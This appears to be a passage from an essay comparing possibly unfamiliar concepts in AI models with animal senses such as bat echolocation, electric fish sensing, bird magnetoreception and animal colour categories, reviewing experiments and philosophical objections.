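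A concept can also lack a short description and still be one that people can grasp. People recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it well enough for a stranger to recognise it. *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024) suggests that people might learn an unfamiliar category used by an AI system from examples. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have a long description, and recommend coining a new word so that people can combine the concept with others without repeating the description.

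The best evidence that people cannot grasp a distinction a model makes would be a lasting failure to teach it to them. Researchers would first have to show that the model's output depends on the distinction. People would then study examples, with feedback and the best available pictures and explanations, and still do no better than chance on new cases. The same teaching method would also have to work for other features of the model. Even then, a better lesson might always succeed later. The case would be stronger if some independently measured limit, such as how many items people can hold in mind, predicted which features they failed to learn.

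A single unexplained success is much weaker evidence. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that surprised expert players. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept may have been behind the move and say that nobody yet understands it. The move could reflect a concept that humans can't grasp, one that nobody has yet managed to extract and name, or no general concept at all.

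The ungraspable grade also faces a philosophical objection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Donald Davidson's conclusion that if aliens were not much like us, nothing they did could count as a language. A parallel view of concepts would make the grade empty by definition, since a state that no human could interpret would not be a concept. But Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers can locate a state, measure it and predict the effects of altering it without being able to say what it represents. Someone who refuses to call such a state a concept would still have to deal with its effects. Pierucci and colleagues compare their argument to Thomas Nagel's about what it is like to be a bat, although Nagel's concerns experience rather than representation.

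### Human choices in non-human data

The main objection to premise 3 is that human choices partly shape even "non-human" data. In *AI world models, ecolinguistics, and ecosophical prediction*, Vallego (2026) argues that developers build human priorities into a model when they choose its sensors, its data and the outcomes it should optimise. Bosch and colleagues argue that current vision models share a human-centred umwelt because they learn from photographs people took of human surroundings, and often from categories people had already named. They suggest that this umwelt may explain why the models resemble human brains.

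Human knowledge and choices also shape more exotic data. Engineers choose a camera's wavelength bands partly based on which wavelengths water and chlorophyll absorb, and analysts often delete bands in which water vapour blocks nearly all the light. Geneticists commonly align DNA fragments to a reference genome, a standard sequence assembled for the species, and may discard fragments that don't match it. Particle detectors save only events that meet criteria physicists set. If people then label the results "wheat" and "forest", or "healthy" and "ill", training directly rewards the model for reproducing human groupings.

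These choices do not refute premise 3 as worded, since a camera designed by people still detects infrared differences that people do not see. The objection is stronger against the step to unnamed distinctions, because an instrument built around known concepts may leave out what does not fit them.

However, choosing an instrument does not fix every regularity in its output. If each of 224 bands recorded only ten levels of brightness, a camera could give $10^{224}$ different readings. Its designers determine this range, but the rocks, leaves, water and light in front of the camera also affect which readings occur and which occur together. Nobody could have listed all those regularities in advance. Vallego accepts that a model trained without labels may find categories that humans have no words for. For example, it might treat a fungus and a tree root as one object because their chemical signals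 are inseparable. Vallego gives no experiment to support this possibility, and insists that even such categories remain limited by the sensors and architecture people chose.

One problem with this reply is that the regularities nobody planned include faults in the instrument and habits of the laboratory, as with the unevenly collected cells of Anna and Maria. Researchers can test for this by varying the human choices. If a grouping still appears with a different set of bands, another reference genome or new labels, those choices are unlikely to have produced it. If it disappears, the original procedure may have produced it, or the new instrument may be unable to detect the difference.

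Human assumptions also affect how researchers inspect the model. Pierucci and colleagues note that researchers usually judge even label-free methods by whether people can put a readable label on the results. So the fact that most features found so far look familiar is only weak evidence that models contain no unfamiliar ones, though it is not evidence that unfamiliar ones exist.

### Reading knowledge out of a model

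Some proposals would have people train a model, extract what it has learned and use that knowledge to make decisions themselves. Distinctions that people don't perceive are no obstacle to this, because people can capture them with an instrument or a formula, as they did with the vegetation index. Distinctions that people haven't named make the work slower, because someone has to find the concept and teach it, but the chess experiment suggests that this can succeed.

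Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if explanatory optimism is true, anything machines come to know could become human knowledge. Distinctions that humans cannot grasp would limit how much of that knowledge people could acquire. Researchers might still isolate the relevant feature and use its value to test for a disease, for example. But they would be using a small part of the model, and they would not understand the feature well enough to work out from it when the test would fail.

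## Echolocation, electric sensing and magnetic sensing in animals

Bats, weakly electric fish and migrating birds use signals that most people cannot sense without instruments. Biologists can record how some of these animals' brains encode the signals and test which objects the animals treat as alike. Researchers need to keep these two kinds of evidence separate, because an animal's brain may encode a signal in an unfamiliar way even if the animal sorts objects much as people do.

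### How bats measure distance

More than 1,000 species of bat echolocate. Most make their calls with the larynx, typically at frequencies between 25 and 150 kilohertz, and a call can be as short as half a millisecond, according to *Adaptive Echolocation and Flight Behaviors in Bats Can Inspire Technology Innovations*. Human hearing stops at about 20 kilohertz. (Some blind people also echolocate, but with tongue clicks that anyone can hear.) The call bounces off an insect or a branch and returns to the bat as an echo. If sound travels at speed $c$ and the echo arrives after a time $t$, the object's distance is

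$$d = \frac{ct}{2}$$

The factor of 2 accounts for the sound travelling out and back. Sound travels about 343 metres per second in air, so each millisecond of delay corresponds to about 17 centimetres of distance to the object. Differences in the echo between the two ears give the object's horizontal direction to within about 1.5 degrees. A flap of skin in the outer ear changes the echo's mix of frequencies depending on the object's height.

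An eye detects direction more simply than an ear does, because its lens sends light from different directions to different parts of the retina. The receptors in an ear are arranged by sound frequency. *Retinofugal Projections Into Visual Brain Structures in the Bat Artibeus planirostris* points out that they have no spatial layout, so the bat's brain has to work out where things are.

Suga and O'Neill (1979) reported in *Neural Axis Representing Target Range* that many neurons in the auditory cortex of moustached bats hardly responded to a call or an echo alone, but fired strongly when an echo followed a call after a particular delay. A neuron can acquire this preference if the pathway leading to it delays the response to the call so that it arrives together with the response to the echo. The preferred delays ran from 0.4 to 18 milliseconds, which corresponds to distances of about 7 centimetres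 to 3.1 metres, and they increased steadily along the surface of the cortex. The cortex therefore contains a map of distance, although no receptor in the ear responds to distance.

Kothari, Wohlgemuth and Moss (2018), in *Dynamic representation of 3D auditory space in the midbrain*, recorded from bats in free flight and found midbrain neurons that responded to objects in a particular direction and at a particular distance. When a bat inspected an object, the neurons became more selective and their strongest responses shifted towards closer distances. The neurons were in the superior colliculus, which also receives visual input. The echo delays used in this code are specific to echolocation, but coding where things are relative to the head would be just as useful to an animal that relied on sight.

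### Whether bats encode time or distance

To convert an echo's delay into a distance, a bat needs the right value for the speed of sound, $c$, which changes with the temperature and composition of the air. It differs by almost 10% between the height of summer and winter, according to Tel Aviv University's *Time Flies and So Do Bats*. To test whether bats learn the value, Amichai and Yovel (2021), in *Echolocating bats rely on an innate speed-of-sound reference*, added helium to the air, which makes sound travel faster. Echoes returned sooner, and the bats landed short of their target. Neither newborn pups nor adults adjusted to the change, so Amichai and Yovel conclude that bats are born with a fixed reference and cannot revise it as adults.

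Suppose a perch is 1.5 metres away and sound travels 10% faster than usual. The echo returns after 8.0 milliseconds instead of 8.7. At the usual speed, an echo taking 8.0 milliseconds would come from a perch 1.36 metres away, so the bat would try to land about 14 centimetres short of the real perch.

Amichai and Yovel also suggest that bats do not translate time into distance. On this view, a bat perceives an insect a metre and a half away as nine milliseconds away. The landing errors alone cannot confirm this, because a bat that converted delays into distances by multiplying them by a fixed number would make the same errors. But the neuroscientist James Simmons independently supports the proposal. He argues that the timing of neural responses to calls and echoes directly affects what bats perceive, and that bats do not fully convert echoes into the kind of spatial display that vision provides.

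If bats do encode time, their code is foreign to human vision, but it makes very little difference to how they group things. As long as the speed of sound stays the same, objects at equal distances have equal echo delays, and nearer objects have shorter ones. The grouping differs only when the air changes. If a bat met one perch on a hot night and another on a cold night, both 1.5 metres away, the delays would differ even though the distances were the same.

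### Sorting objects by their echoes

Of two objects with the same shape, the larger returns a longer echo because it is deeper, and a louder one because it has more surface. *Object-Oriented Echo Perception and Cortical Representation in Echolocating Bats* (Firzlaff, Schuchmann and colleagues, 2007) tested whether bats can recognise a shape despite these changes. The researchers trained bats on simulated echoes from standard versions of imaginary objects, then played them echoes from enlarged and reduced versions. The bats matched most of these to the right standard without further training. Of 109 units recorded in the cortex, 14 responded to an object regardless of its size. These units responded more strongly to echoes in which length and loudness changed together, as they do with real objects.

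People group objects in the same way, though from different sensory input: they recognise a cup whether it is large or small. Bats judge an object's width partly by the loudness of its echo and partly by the range of angles from which the echo arrives. In nature, these two cues usually match. *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus* (2020) describes bats flying down a corridor blocked by objects whose cues did not match. The bats crashed into large walls that returned weak echoes. Their calls indicated that they had detected the walls, so they did not crash simply because they heard nothing.

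A person who can see such a wall groups it with all other walls, but the bats apparently did not treat it as an obstacle when steering. Examining the bats' sensors could not have revealed this difference in grouping, because the echoes contained evidence of the wall. The bats went wrong in combining two cues that rarely conflict outside a laboratory. Such an error does not require an unfamiliar concept, since people make comparable mistakes with clean glass doors.

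### The electric image

The elephantnose fish (*Gnathonemus petersii*) lives in rivers in West and Central Africa and is active mainly at dusk and at night. An organ in its tail gives off weak electric pulses, each creating an electric field in the surrounding water. An object that conducts better than the water draws current towards itself and increases the current through the nearest patch of skin, while one that conducts worse reduces it. Receptors in the skin detect these changes, and researchers call the pattern of changes across the skin the electric image.

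No lens focuses this image, so it becomes weaker and more blurred as an object moves away. Its strength also depends on the object's size and material, which means that a weak image could come from a small object nearby or a large one further off. Von der Emde and colleagues (1998), in *Electric fish measure distance in the dark*, proposed that the fish solve this problem with a ratio:

$$r = \frac{\text{steepest slope of the image}}{\text{greatest amplitude of the image}}$$

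Suppose an object produces an image with an amplitude of 8 and a steepest slope of 4, in arbitrary units. The ratio of slope to amplitude is 0.5. A larger object at the same distance might double both values, to 16 and 8, but the ratio would stay the same, as the vegetation index does when both of its inputs double. If the first object moves away and its image changes to an amplitude of 2 and a steepest slope of 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.25.

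The researchers trained fish in the dark to choose the more distant of two objects. The fish managed this with objects of different sizes and materials, but they consistently treated spheres as further away than cubes at the same distance. The ratio predicts this mistake because a sphere's image slopes more gradually than a cube's. The mistake is good evidence for the proposed mechanism because a fish that measured distance in some other way would have had no reason to make it.

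The fish can therefore judge distance without two eyes or an echo. The ratio it uses is specific to electric sensing, although people also use blur as a cue to distance. The fish ends up with the same quantity, distance, that a bat gets from echo delays and a person gets from sight.

People have no sense for capacitance, the ability of an object to store electric charge. A piece of metal or plastic mainly changes the strength of the fish's pulse, but living tissue also changes the pulse's shape over time, because cell membranes store charge. The organs that detect these changes contain two types of receptor cell. One responds mainly to the pulse's strength, and the other also responds to changes in its shape. By comparing their signals, the fish can separate capacitance from resistance, much as human brains separate colour from brightness by comparing signals from different cones.

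According to *Electrosensory capture during multisensory discrimination of nearby objects* (Schumacher, Burt de Perera and von der Emde, 2017), the fish can use these electrical properties to tell whether an object is animate. This helps it hunt insect larvae in the dark, when it has to distinguish a larva under the sand from a pebble. Humans don't perceive these properties, in the sense used earlier, but they have names for them, and engineers measure them with a cheap meter. The distinction the fish draws is also close to the one people make between living and non-living things.

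The match is imperfect, because an electronic capacitor changes the pulse in a similar way to a larva, and a person would never group the two. Whether the fish's category is "living thing" or "thing that stores charge" depends on how it treats capacitors after learning that they are not food, and not on its receptors alone.

### A compass without north

People invented the magnetic compass long before biologists showed that birds have one, and the birds' version works differently. In Europe the Earth's magnetic field points north and steeply downwards. A needle on a level card responds only to the horizontal part of the field. Wolfgang and Roswitha Wiltschko, in *Magnetic Compass of European Robins* (1972), used coils to change the horizontal and vertical parts separately around caged robins, which try to fly north in spring:

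| Direction of the field | Level needle | Robins in spring |
|---|---|---|
| North and down (natural) | North | North |
| North and up | North | South |
| South and down | South | South |
| South and up | South | North |

The robins headed towards the end of the field line that sloped downwards. The first and last rows are the same sloping line with its direction reversed, and the robins did not tell them apart. If $B$ is the magnetic field and $h$ the reading of the robin's compass,

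$$h(B) = h(-B)$$

A field and its reverse are therefore metamers for the robins' compass, meaning that it cannot tell them apart. A compass needle responds differently to those two fields, but it responds the same way to the fields in the first and second rows, which the robins distinguish. Neither way of grouping the fields is finer than the other, as with the microscope and the sequencing machine.

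Biologists call this an inclination compass. It distinguishes poleward from equatorward, because field lines slope down towards the nearer magnetic pole in both hemispheres. A person would say that a garden warbler migrating from Europe to southern Africa flies south the whole way. By its magnetic compass, the bird flies equatorward until it reaches the magnetic equator, where the field lines are horizontal and the compass gives no direction, and then poleward. This doesn't show that the warbler has no grasp of "south", because birds also use the sun and the stars.

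### What detects the magnetic field

Unlike with echolocation and electric sensing, nobody has established which cells detect the magnetic field in birds. The best-known proposal is that birds sense it with cryptochromes, light-sensitive proteins in the eye. When blue light strikes a cryptochrome, an electron can move along a chain of amino acids inside the protein and leave two molecules that each have an unpaired electron. The spins of these two electrons switch between two joint states, and a magnetic field affects how often they are in each. This could change how much of some chemical product the protein makes. The effect depends on the angle between the protein and the field line but does not distinguish the line's two directions, so it would explain why robins have an inclination compass.

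Xu, Jarocha and colleagues (2021) tested the protein itself in *Magnetic sensitivity of cryptochrome 4 from a migratory songbird*. They produced the robin's version of cryptochrome 4 in the laboratory and found that magnetic fields affected its reaction to light. Altering amino acids in the chain changed or removed the effect, as the proposal predicts. The robin protein was also more sensitive than the versions from chickens and pigeons, which do not migrate. But the proteins were in solution, not in an eye, and the fields were many times stronger than the Earth's. Pigeons also seem to use the magnetic field to find their way home, which complicates the comparison with them.

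Behavioural evidence supports this mechanism. Robins orient under blue and green light but usually not under red. Engels and colleagues reported in 2014 that robins on a university campus in Oldenburg could not use their magnetic compass until the researchers screened the birds' huts against weak radio-frequency noise, which should disturb electron spins but not iron particles. However, some groups of birds, including parrots and hummingbirds, have lost the gene for cryptochrome 4. Bassetto and colleagues (2023) also found no effect of magnetic fields on 97,658 fruit flies in a maze and 10,960 in a climbing task, which casts doubt on earlier fly studies that had seemed to confirm that cryptochromes can support a magnetic sense. Negative results in flies do not rule out the mechanism in robins, but they weaken the case that it is widespread.

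One rival proposal is that tiny crystals of magnetite, an iron oxide, turn with the magnetic field and pull on nerve cells. Treiber and colleagues weakened this proposal in 2012 by showing that iron-rich cells in pigeons' beaks, which researchers had taken for magnetic sensors, were mostly immune cells. Another rival is electromagnetic induction. When a bird moves its head in a magnetic field, small voltages arise in the fluid-filled canals of the inner ear, and sensitive cells there might detect them.

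Two studies from 2025 suggest that a single mechanism may not explain magnetic sensing. In *Learned magnetic map cues and two mechanisms of magnetoreception in turtles*, Goforth and colleagues fed young loggerhead turtles in a tank whose magnetic field copied that of a particular place in the ocean. The turtles learned to expect food in that field but not in the field of another place. Radio-frequency fields did not affect this response but did disrupt the turtles' ability to keep a compass direction. Goforth and colleagues conclude that the turtles' sense of location and their compass depend on different mechanisms, and that the sense of location is unlikely to rely on the chemical process proposed for cryptochromes. The compass result supports a cryptochrome compass only indirectly, because the radio-frequency fields might have interfered with the compass in some other way.

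In the other study, *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain*, Nordmann and colleagues exposed pigeons to changing magnetic fields and then searched the whole brain for neurons that had been active. They found increased activity, in both darkness and light, in a region that receives input from the balance organs of the inner ear. Cells in the inner-ear canals also had the molecules needed to detect small voltages. These results favour induction in pigeons and count against a purely light-dependent sense. But the pigeons did not have to navigate, so the study doesn't show that they use the signal to find their way. Robins might rely on a different mechanism.

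The turtle experiment is relevant to the comparison with models however turtles turn out to sense magnetic fields. Two stretches of open ocean can look identical to a person on a boat but differ in magnetic strength and inclination, and turtles can learn which one is associated with food. This is another distinction that people don't perceive but have named, since they had already charted both quantities to navigate ships.

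### Whether senses report properties of the world

The philosopher Kathleen Akins, in *Of Sensory Systems and the "Aboutness" of Mental States* (1996), criticised the natural habit of describing senses by the properties they detect, which for these three would be properties such as distance, capacitance and the direction of the magnetic field. On the view she criticised, a sense works like a measuring instrument. It should always produce the same signal for the same property, and its signals should preserve the relations between properties, so that a warmer object produces a signal for "warmer".

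Akins uses the human sense of temperature as her main counterexample. The skin has separate receptors for warm and cold, in proportions that vary across the body. Many of them respond strongly when the temperature changes, then more weakly once it is steady. Lukewarm water therefore feels warm to a hand that has been in cold water and cool to one that has been in hot water. This makes the skin a poor thermometer, but it suits an animal that has to protect its tissues, since a rapid change is more dangerous than a steady mild temperature and some parts of the body tolerate less than others. Akins calls such senses narcissistic because their signals concern what a stimulus means for the animal's body and needs.

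The robin's compass fits this description fairly well. A bird that has to leave the Arctic before winter needs to know which way the equator lies, and it can know this without knowing which end of the field line is magnetic north. The bat's fixed reference for the speed of sound also fits, if errors of a few centimetres rarely make a bat miss its prey.

The electric fish's ratio and the moustached bat's delay-tuned neurons fit Akins's argument less well. Both vary in an orderly way with distance, and the fish's ratio stays nearly the same when size and material change. These cases don't refute Akins, who argues only that senses need not track properties. An animal that catches moving prey needs to know how far away the prey is, so a signal that tracks distance is useful to it. But her argument does mean that researchers must show that a neural signal tracks a property, and can't assume it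 does because the signal is useful. The same applies to the internal states of a trained model.

Akins also asks how an animal with such senses could come to represent objects that stay the same while its own signals change. An animal may not need to do this to guide its movements. To find out whether animals do represent objects this way, researchers can test whether they still use information from one sense when they switch to another.

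### One flight path, two maps

Geva-Sagiv, Romani and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal global remapping for different sensory modalities in flying bats*, studied the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation. Many neurons there are place cells, each of which fires when the animal is in a particular location. Egyptian fruit bats, which have good eyesight and echolocate with tongue clicks, flew back and forth along the same path, using vision in the light and echolocation in the dark.

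Many cells in one region shifted their preferred locations between vision and echolocation, and cells in a neighbouring region turned on or off. If the hippocampus held one abstract map of the path, each cell should have fired in the same place under both conditions. The preferred locations were also more sharply defined under vision, which gives finer spatial detail than echolocation. The researchers describe the result as an atlas with several maps.

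This is strong evidence that even a representation in the brain far removed from the ear and the eye depends on which sense the bat is using. It is weaker evidence that the bats treated the path as two different places. Place cells in rats can also change their preferred locations when an experimenter changes the colour of a wall, so a new map doesn't require a new sense. Each of the bats' maps also still represented positions along the same path, and the two could be equally useful for navigating it.

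Later behavioural work with the same species suggests that bats can use in the dark what they learned in the light. In *Spatial priors affect sensory weighting in navigation and landing*, bats that began their training in the dark failed over hundreds of trials to find a perch at a fixed location. Bats that learned the task first in the light relied heavily on the remembered location when the lights went out. When the experimenters moved the perch by 15 centimetres, these bats landed on it in only half the trials and aimed their sonar at its new position in only 5%. However, they may have echolocated while learning in the light, so the experiment does not show transfer from vision alone.

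Echolocation can also help an animal find its way to places far beyond the range of a single call. In *Acoustic cognitive map–based navigation in echolocating bats* (2024), researchers moved wild Kuhl's pipistrelles away from home and interfered with their vision, smell and magnetic sense. The bats could still work out where they were and navigate for several kilometres by echolocation alone, although they did better when they could also see.

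### Recognising an object through another sense

Cross-modal recognition is a more direct test of whether an animal's senses share a representation of objects. The animal learns an object through one sense, then has to recognise it through a second sense it has not yet used on that object. If it succeeds at once, it must have stored something about the object that the second sense can also detect.

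In 1995, Adam Pack and Louis Herman tested whether a bottlenose dolphin could match objects between echolocation and vision. According to Herman, the dolphin echolocated objects under water in a box with an opaque front, so it couldn't see them. It viewed objects in the air, where a dolphin's echolocation doesn't work, or on a television screen. The experiment used 16 shapes in eight pairs, and the dolphin matched them immediately, both from echolocation to vision and from vision to echolocation.

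*The Relevance of Ecological Transitions to Intelligence in Marine Mammals* takes such results as evidence that dolphins represent objects in a form that either sense can use. However, the same object returns different echoes when it turns, and *Recognition of aspect-dependent geometric solids by an echolocating Atlantic bottlenosed dolphin* notes that earlier studies had suggested that dolphins cannot automatically work out an object's structure. The dolphin had also spent years in surroundings it could both see and echolocate, so it may have learned which echoes usually go with which outlines and applied this to the new shapes.

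Electric fish also transferred what they had learned between senses in both directions. In Schumacher et al. (2016), elephantnose fish learned to choose between two objects using only vision or only the electric sense, and could then do the task with the other sense. The University of Bonn's *Small brain* (2016) reports that there were ten fish and that the objects were a sphere and a cuboid. The researchers isolated vision by giving an object the same electrical properties as the water, which made it electrically undetectable, and isolated the electric sense by turning off the lights. The fish has no cerebral cortex, so the transfer does not depend on one.

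Within about two centimetres of an object, the fish relied on their electric sense and ignored what they saw. In a 2017 study, Schumacher and colleagues trained five fish with both senses available, then tested them with coloured objects that were electrically invisible, one centimetre behind a gate. Three of the five performed at chance. The researchers then cut the nerve connection to the electric organ in two of these three, so they could no longer produce pulses. Both then chose correctly in at least 80% of trials. They had learned what the objects looked like but had not used this knowledge while their electric sense detected nothing there.

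The same study found that the fish used different object features with each sense. Fish tested by vision rejected any object with roughly the same outer dimensions as the wrong one, while fish using the electric sense relied on more specific features. A fish could therefore treat a new object as the familiar one by sight but not by electric sense. Successful transfer between the senses when choosing between a sphere and a cuboid shows that the two groupings overlap enough for that choice, but not that they have the same boundaries.

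Transfer between the senses was less even for landmarks. In *Sensory influence on navigation in the weakly electric fish Gnathonemus petersii* (2017), fish that had learned to use visual landmarks could also use electrical ones, though less efficiently. Fish trained on electrical landmarks never learned the task, probably because the electric sense has a short range. The experiment therefore could not test transfer from electrical to visual landmarks.

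In bats, the evidence for transfer between senses is best from echolocation to vision. Danilovich and Yovel (2019), in *Integrating vision and echolocation for navigation and perception in bats*, found that Egyptian fruit bats could distinguish some objects by echolocation and then recognise them by sight. But when bats learned to tell a triangular object from a cylinder with both senses available, they relied on vision alone and could not do the task in total darkness. This shows that they had not stored the shapes in a form that echolocation could use, though it was not a strict test of transfer from vision to echolocation, because the bats were free to echolocate during training. Danilovich and Yovel also found that the bats gave vision more weight when deciding where to fly and echolocation more weight when approaching an obstacle.

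All these animals had used both senses before the experiments began. To exclude earlier learning, *First-sight recognition of touched objects shows that chicks can solve Molyneux's problem* tested newly hatched chicks that had never seen anything. The chicks spent time in darkness with either smooth or bumpy cubes. When they first saw such objects, their choices depended on which kind they had touched, even within the first minute. Chicks can therefore link touch and sight without having experienced both together, at least for smooth and bumpy surfaces.

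Success on such a test can still have a simple explanation. In *Bumblebees distinguish floral scent patterns*, bees that had learned how scent was arranged on an artificial flower preferred the same arrangement when it appeared as a visual pattern. The bees might have formed an abstract idea of a cross or a circle, or they might have learned a rule about where to move on the flower, which would work for both scented and coloured spots.

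These experiments support the conclusion that animals can connect very different senses through object properties that both senses detect, chiefly shape, texture and location. The experiments cannot show how much an animal's groupings of objects depend on one sense alone, because the experimenter has to choose a difference that both senses can detect. For example, two objects that differ only in capacitance look the same, so no test of visual transfer could reveal a category that an electric fish bases purely on capacitance.

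The early stages of processing therefore support the argument from different senses more than the later stages do. Echo delays, electric slopes and the tilt of magnetic field lines have no close counterpart in the human eye, and the bats' place cells show that such differences can persist deep into the brain. But animals often use these unfamiliar signals to make distinctions that humans also make, such as near versus far or living versus non-living.

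## Colour categories in animals and in models that see many wavelengths

Wavelength varies smoothly, and nothing in the spectrum marks where green ends and blue begins. If an animal treats a range of wavelengths as one category, the boundaries must come from something about the animal or its way of life. Researchers can show the same series of colours to several species, and to some models, and compare where each one divides it.

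### Discriminating, generalising and perceiving categorically

An animal discriminates two colours if it can learn to respond to one and not to the other. It generalises if, after learning to respond to one colour, it responds in the same way to a new one. Neither ability requires categories, because the animal's response could weaken steadily, with no sudden drop, as new colours differed more from the trained one.

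Categorical perception requires more. The animal must sort a continuous series into groups, and it must tell apart two colours from different groups more easily than two equally different colours from the same group. The result depends heavily on what "equally different" means. Equal steps in wavelength won't do, because people can detect a change of 1 nanometre in some parts of the spectrum but need 8 in others. Researchers therefore often estimate the difference from the receptors. For an eye with two receptor types, a standard model gives the distance between two colours as

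$$\Delta S = \frac{|\Delta f_1 - \Delta f_2|}{\sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2}}$$

Here $\Delta f$ is the change in the logarithm of the light a receptor type catches, and $e$ is that receptor type's noise. Suppose two receptor types each have a noise of 0.1, and a change of colour increases one type's catch by 20% without changing the other's. Then $\Delta S$ is about $0.18/0.14$, or 1.3. A brighter light of the same colour raises both logarithms equally, so $\Delta S$ is zero.

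The size of the colour difference also matters. According to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, Witzel and Gegenfurtner found no correlation between people's colour boundaries and the smallest differences they could detect. Many other studies found that boundaries affect how people perceive larger differences. An animal experiment that uses only barely visible differences could therefore miss categories the animal has.

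### Twelve receptor types in mantis shrimps

Some mantis shrimps, crustaceans that hunt on coral reefs, have twelve types of colour receptor. Each type responds to a narrow range of wavelengths somewhere between 300 and 720 nanometres. *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (Streets, England and Marshall, 2022) cites calculations that about four types would capture almost all the colour information on Earth if the brain compared their signals.

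Hanne Thoen and colleagues tested in 2014 whether the extra receptors let the animals make finer distinctions. As Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told* describes, they trained between four and seven animals of a small species to recognise ten colours. They then measured how far apart in wavelength two colours had to be before the animals could tell them apart. Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, compare the result with those for other animals. Each range covers different parts of the spectrum:

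| Animal | Smallest detectable difference (nanometres) |
|---|---|
| Mantis shrimp | 15–25 |
| Honeybee | 5–20 |
| Goldfish | 3–20 |
| Butterfly | under 1 to 15 |
| Human | 1–8 |

Most animals with colour vision use opponent coding, in which nerve cells compare the signals of receptors with different sensitivities. A small shift in wavelength raises one signal and lowers another, so the comparison detects it. Thoen and colleagues concluded that mantis shrimps do not use conventional opponent coding. In the abstract reprinted in *Study finds mantis shrimp process vision differently than other organisms (w/ video)* (2014), they propose that the animals scan a scene with their eyes and recognise colours instead of finely discriminating them. On one account, the receptor type with the strongest response determines the colour, which in effect sorts light into twelve bins.

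If the twelve bins divided the range evenly, each would be 35 nanometres wide. If two neighbouring receptor types responded most strongly at 500 and 535 nanometres, lights at 505 and 512 would both fall into the lower bin and look the same, while lights at 515 and 520 would fall on either side of the edge and look different. A pure binning system would be an extreme case of categorical perception. The coarse discrimination that Thoen and colleagues measured is consistent with binning but does not establish it. Pure binning also predicts very fine discrimination near an edge, and the measured thresholds never drop below 15 nanometres, although the ten training colours could have missed the edges.

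Later experiments suggest that binning is not the whole explanation. Pale colours excite the twelve receptor types in much the same pattern as grey, so an animal that relied on the pattern alone should confuse them with grey. Streets and colleagues found that mantis shrimps could tell pale red, orange, green and blue from grey. When Wang and Marshall placed coloured filters over the tanks, the animals could still tell green and red targets from grey under green and red light, though they struggled with blue targets under blue light. Wang and Marshall conclude that the animals combine binning with opponent coding. The vision scientist Daniel Osorio had already argued, in Science News' *Mantis shrimp’s bizarre visual system may save brainpower*, that there must be some unknown complexity, or the animals would not recognise a colour when the lighting changed.

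The animals may see colour better than their performance in the laboratory suggests. Streets and colleagues found that performance declined over time under artificial light, probably because the animals' visual pigments changed. They suggest re-examining other behavioural tests of colour vision for the same effect.

None of these experiments measured how many colour categories a mantis shrimp has. The number of receptor types doesn't tell us, because the same twelve signals could be sorted into twelve categories, read as a smooth scale, or handled by some mixture of the two. A different eye also doesn't guarantee a different method of decoding. *Evolution of neural computations* (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) reports a parallel between the strategies that mantis shrimps and primates use to decode colour, although mantis shrimps do it near the eye and primates much further along in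 the brain.

### Colours outside the rainbow

Birds have four types of cone and, unlike mantis shrimps, seem to see many additional colours with them. Purple is a non-spectral colour for people, meaning that no single wavelength produces it. People see it when light stimulates their blue-sensitive and red-sensitive cones much more than their green-sensitive cones, which respond most to wavelengths in between.

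With three cone types, only one pair, blue and red, is not adjacent in the spectrum. A fourth type, sensitive to ultraviolet, adds two more such pairs, ultraviolet with green and ultraviolet with red. Further combinations stimulate three types. Ultraviolet with yellow is one, because yellow light stimulates both the green-sensitive and the red-sensitive cones.

*Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors* (Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues, 2020) reports colour tests on trained wild hummingbirds. The birds could discriminate a variety of non-spectral colours, including purple and mixtures of ultraviolet with red, green and yellow. The researchers also analysed about 3,300 plumage and plant colours and estimated that birds perceive many of them as non-spectral. This suggests that birds encounter non-spectral colours in their surroundings, not only in experiments.

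A hummingbird could distinguish two feathers that look the same colour to a person if only one of them also reflects ultraviolet. This is good evidence that hummingbirds can discriminate colours that people can't, but not that they group those colours into categories. To show that "ultraviolet-green" is a category for hummingbirds, researchers would have to train a bird to respond to one mixture of ultraviolet and green, then test whether it responded the same way to other such mixtures. They would also have to find a boundary at which the bird's discrimination suddenly improved.

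### How chicks fill in between two colours

To test generalisation, Jones, Osorio and Baddeley (2001), in *Colour categorization by domestic chicks*, trained chicks with food on one or two colours and then offered them new ones. In one condition, the training colours were ones people would call red and greenish-yellow. The chicks generalised to colours between these two but not to colours outside that range. Jones (2001) also reports that the chicks preferred an intermediate colour to the two training colours.

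The researchers compared these results with a Bayesian model in which the animal estimates which range of colours goes with food. Suppose seven colours lie in a row and a chick has found food with colours 3 and 5. Every unbroken range that contains 3 and 5 also contains 4, but only some contain 6, so the chick should respond strongly to 4 and less to 6. The simple model predicts no preference for 4 over 3 or 5, since all three belong to every possible range. But if the chick is unsure exactly which colours it saw, 3 and 5 might lie just outside the range, which makes 4 the safest choice. Jones and colleagues had to add this kind of uncertainty to the model to explain the preference.

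Chicks trained on red and blue generalised to purple. Chicks trained on yellow and blue did not generalise to grey, although grey lies on a straight line between the two in colour space. Everyday English also has no colour word that covers yellow, grey and blue, so in this respect the chicks' groupings resemble human ones.

These chicks applied a grouping to colours they had not seen in training, which meets the first of the three conditions for a concept. But the experimenters chose the examples that defined the grouping, so the results show how chicks extend a category from examples, not whether they divide the spectrum at fixed places of their own.

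### Two finches with similar eyes

Male zebra finches have beaks that range from light orange to dark red, and females prefer red ones. Caves, Green and colleagues tested whether females perceive this range categorically (*Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, 2018). They chose eight colours from orange to red that were roughly equally spaced according to a model of the birds' receptors, then glued half-discs of coloured paper together to make discs of one colour or two.

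In each trial a female faced six discs, each covering a small well. Two discs combined a pair of colours, and the other four had a single colour. She had learned to look for seeds under the two-coloured discs, so she passed the trial if she flipped both of these before any other. A bird that saw no difference between the two colours would do this by chance in one trial out of fifteen:

$$\frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{5} = \frac{1}{15}$$

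The researchers first paired the colour at each end of the series with all the others. Performance jumped between colours 5 and 6, whichever end they started from. They then compared pairs that were always two steps apart. The 26 birds passed an average of 26 percentage points more often when a pair crossed the boundary between 5 and 6. In the first set of trials, crossing the boundary had helped the birds about as much as moving three steps within a category.

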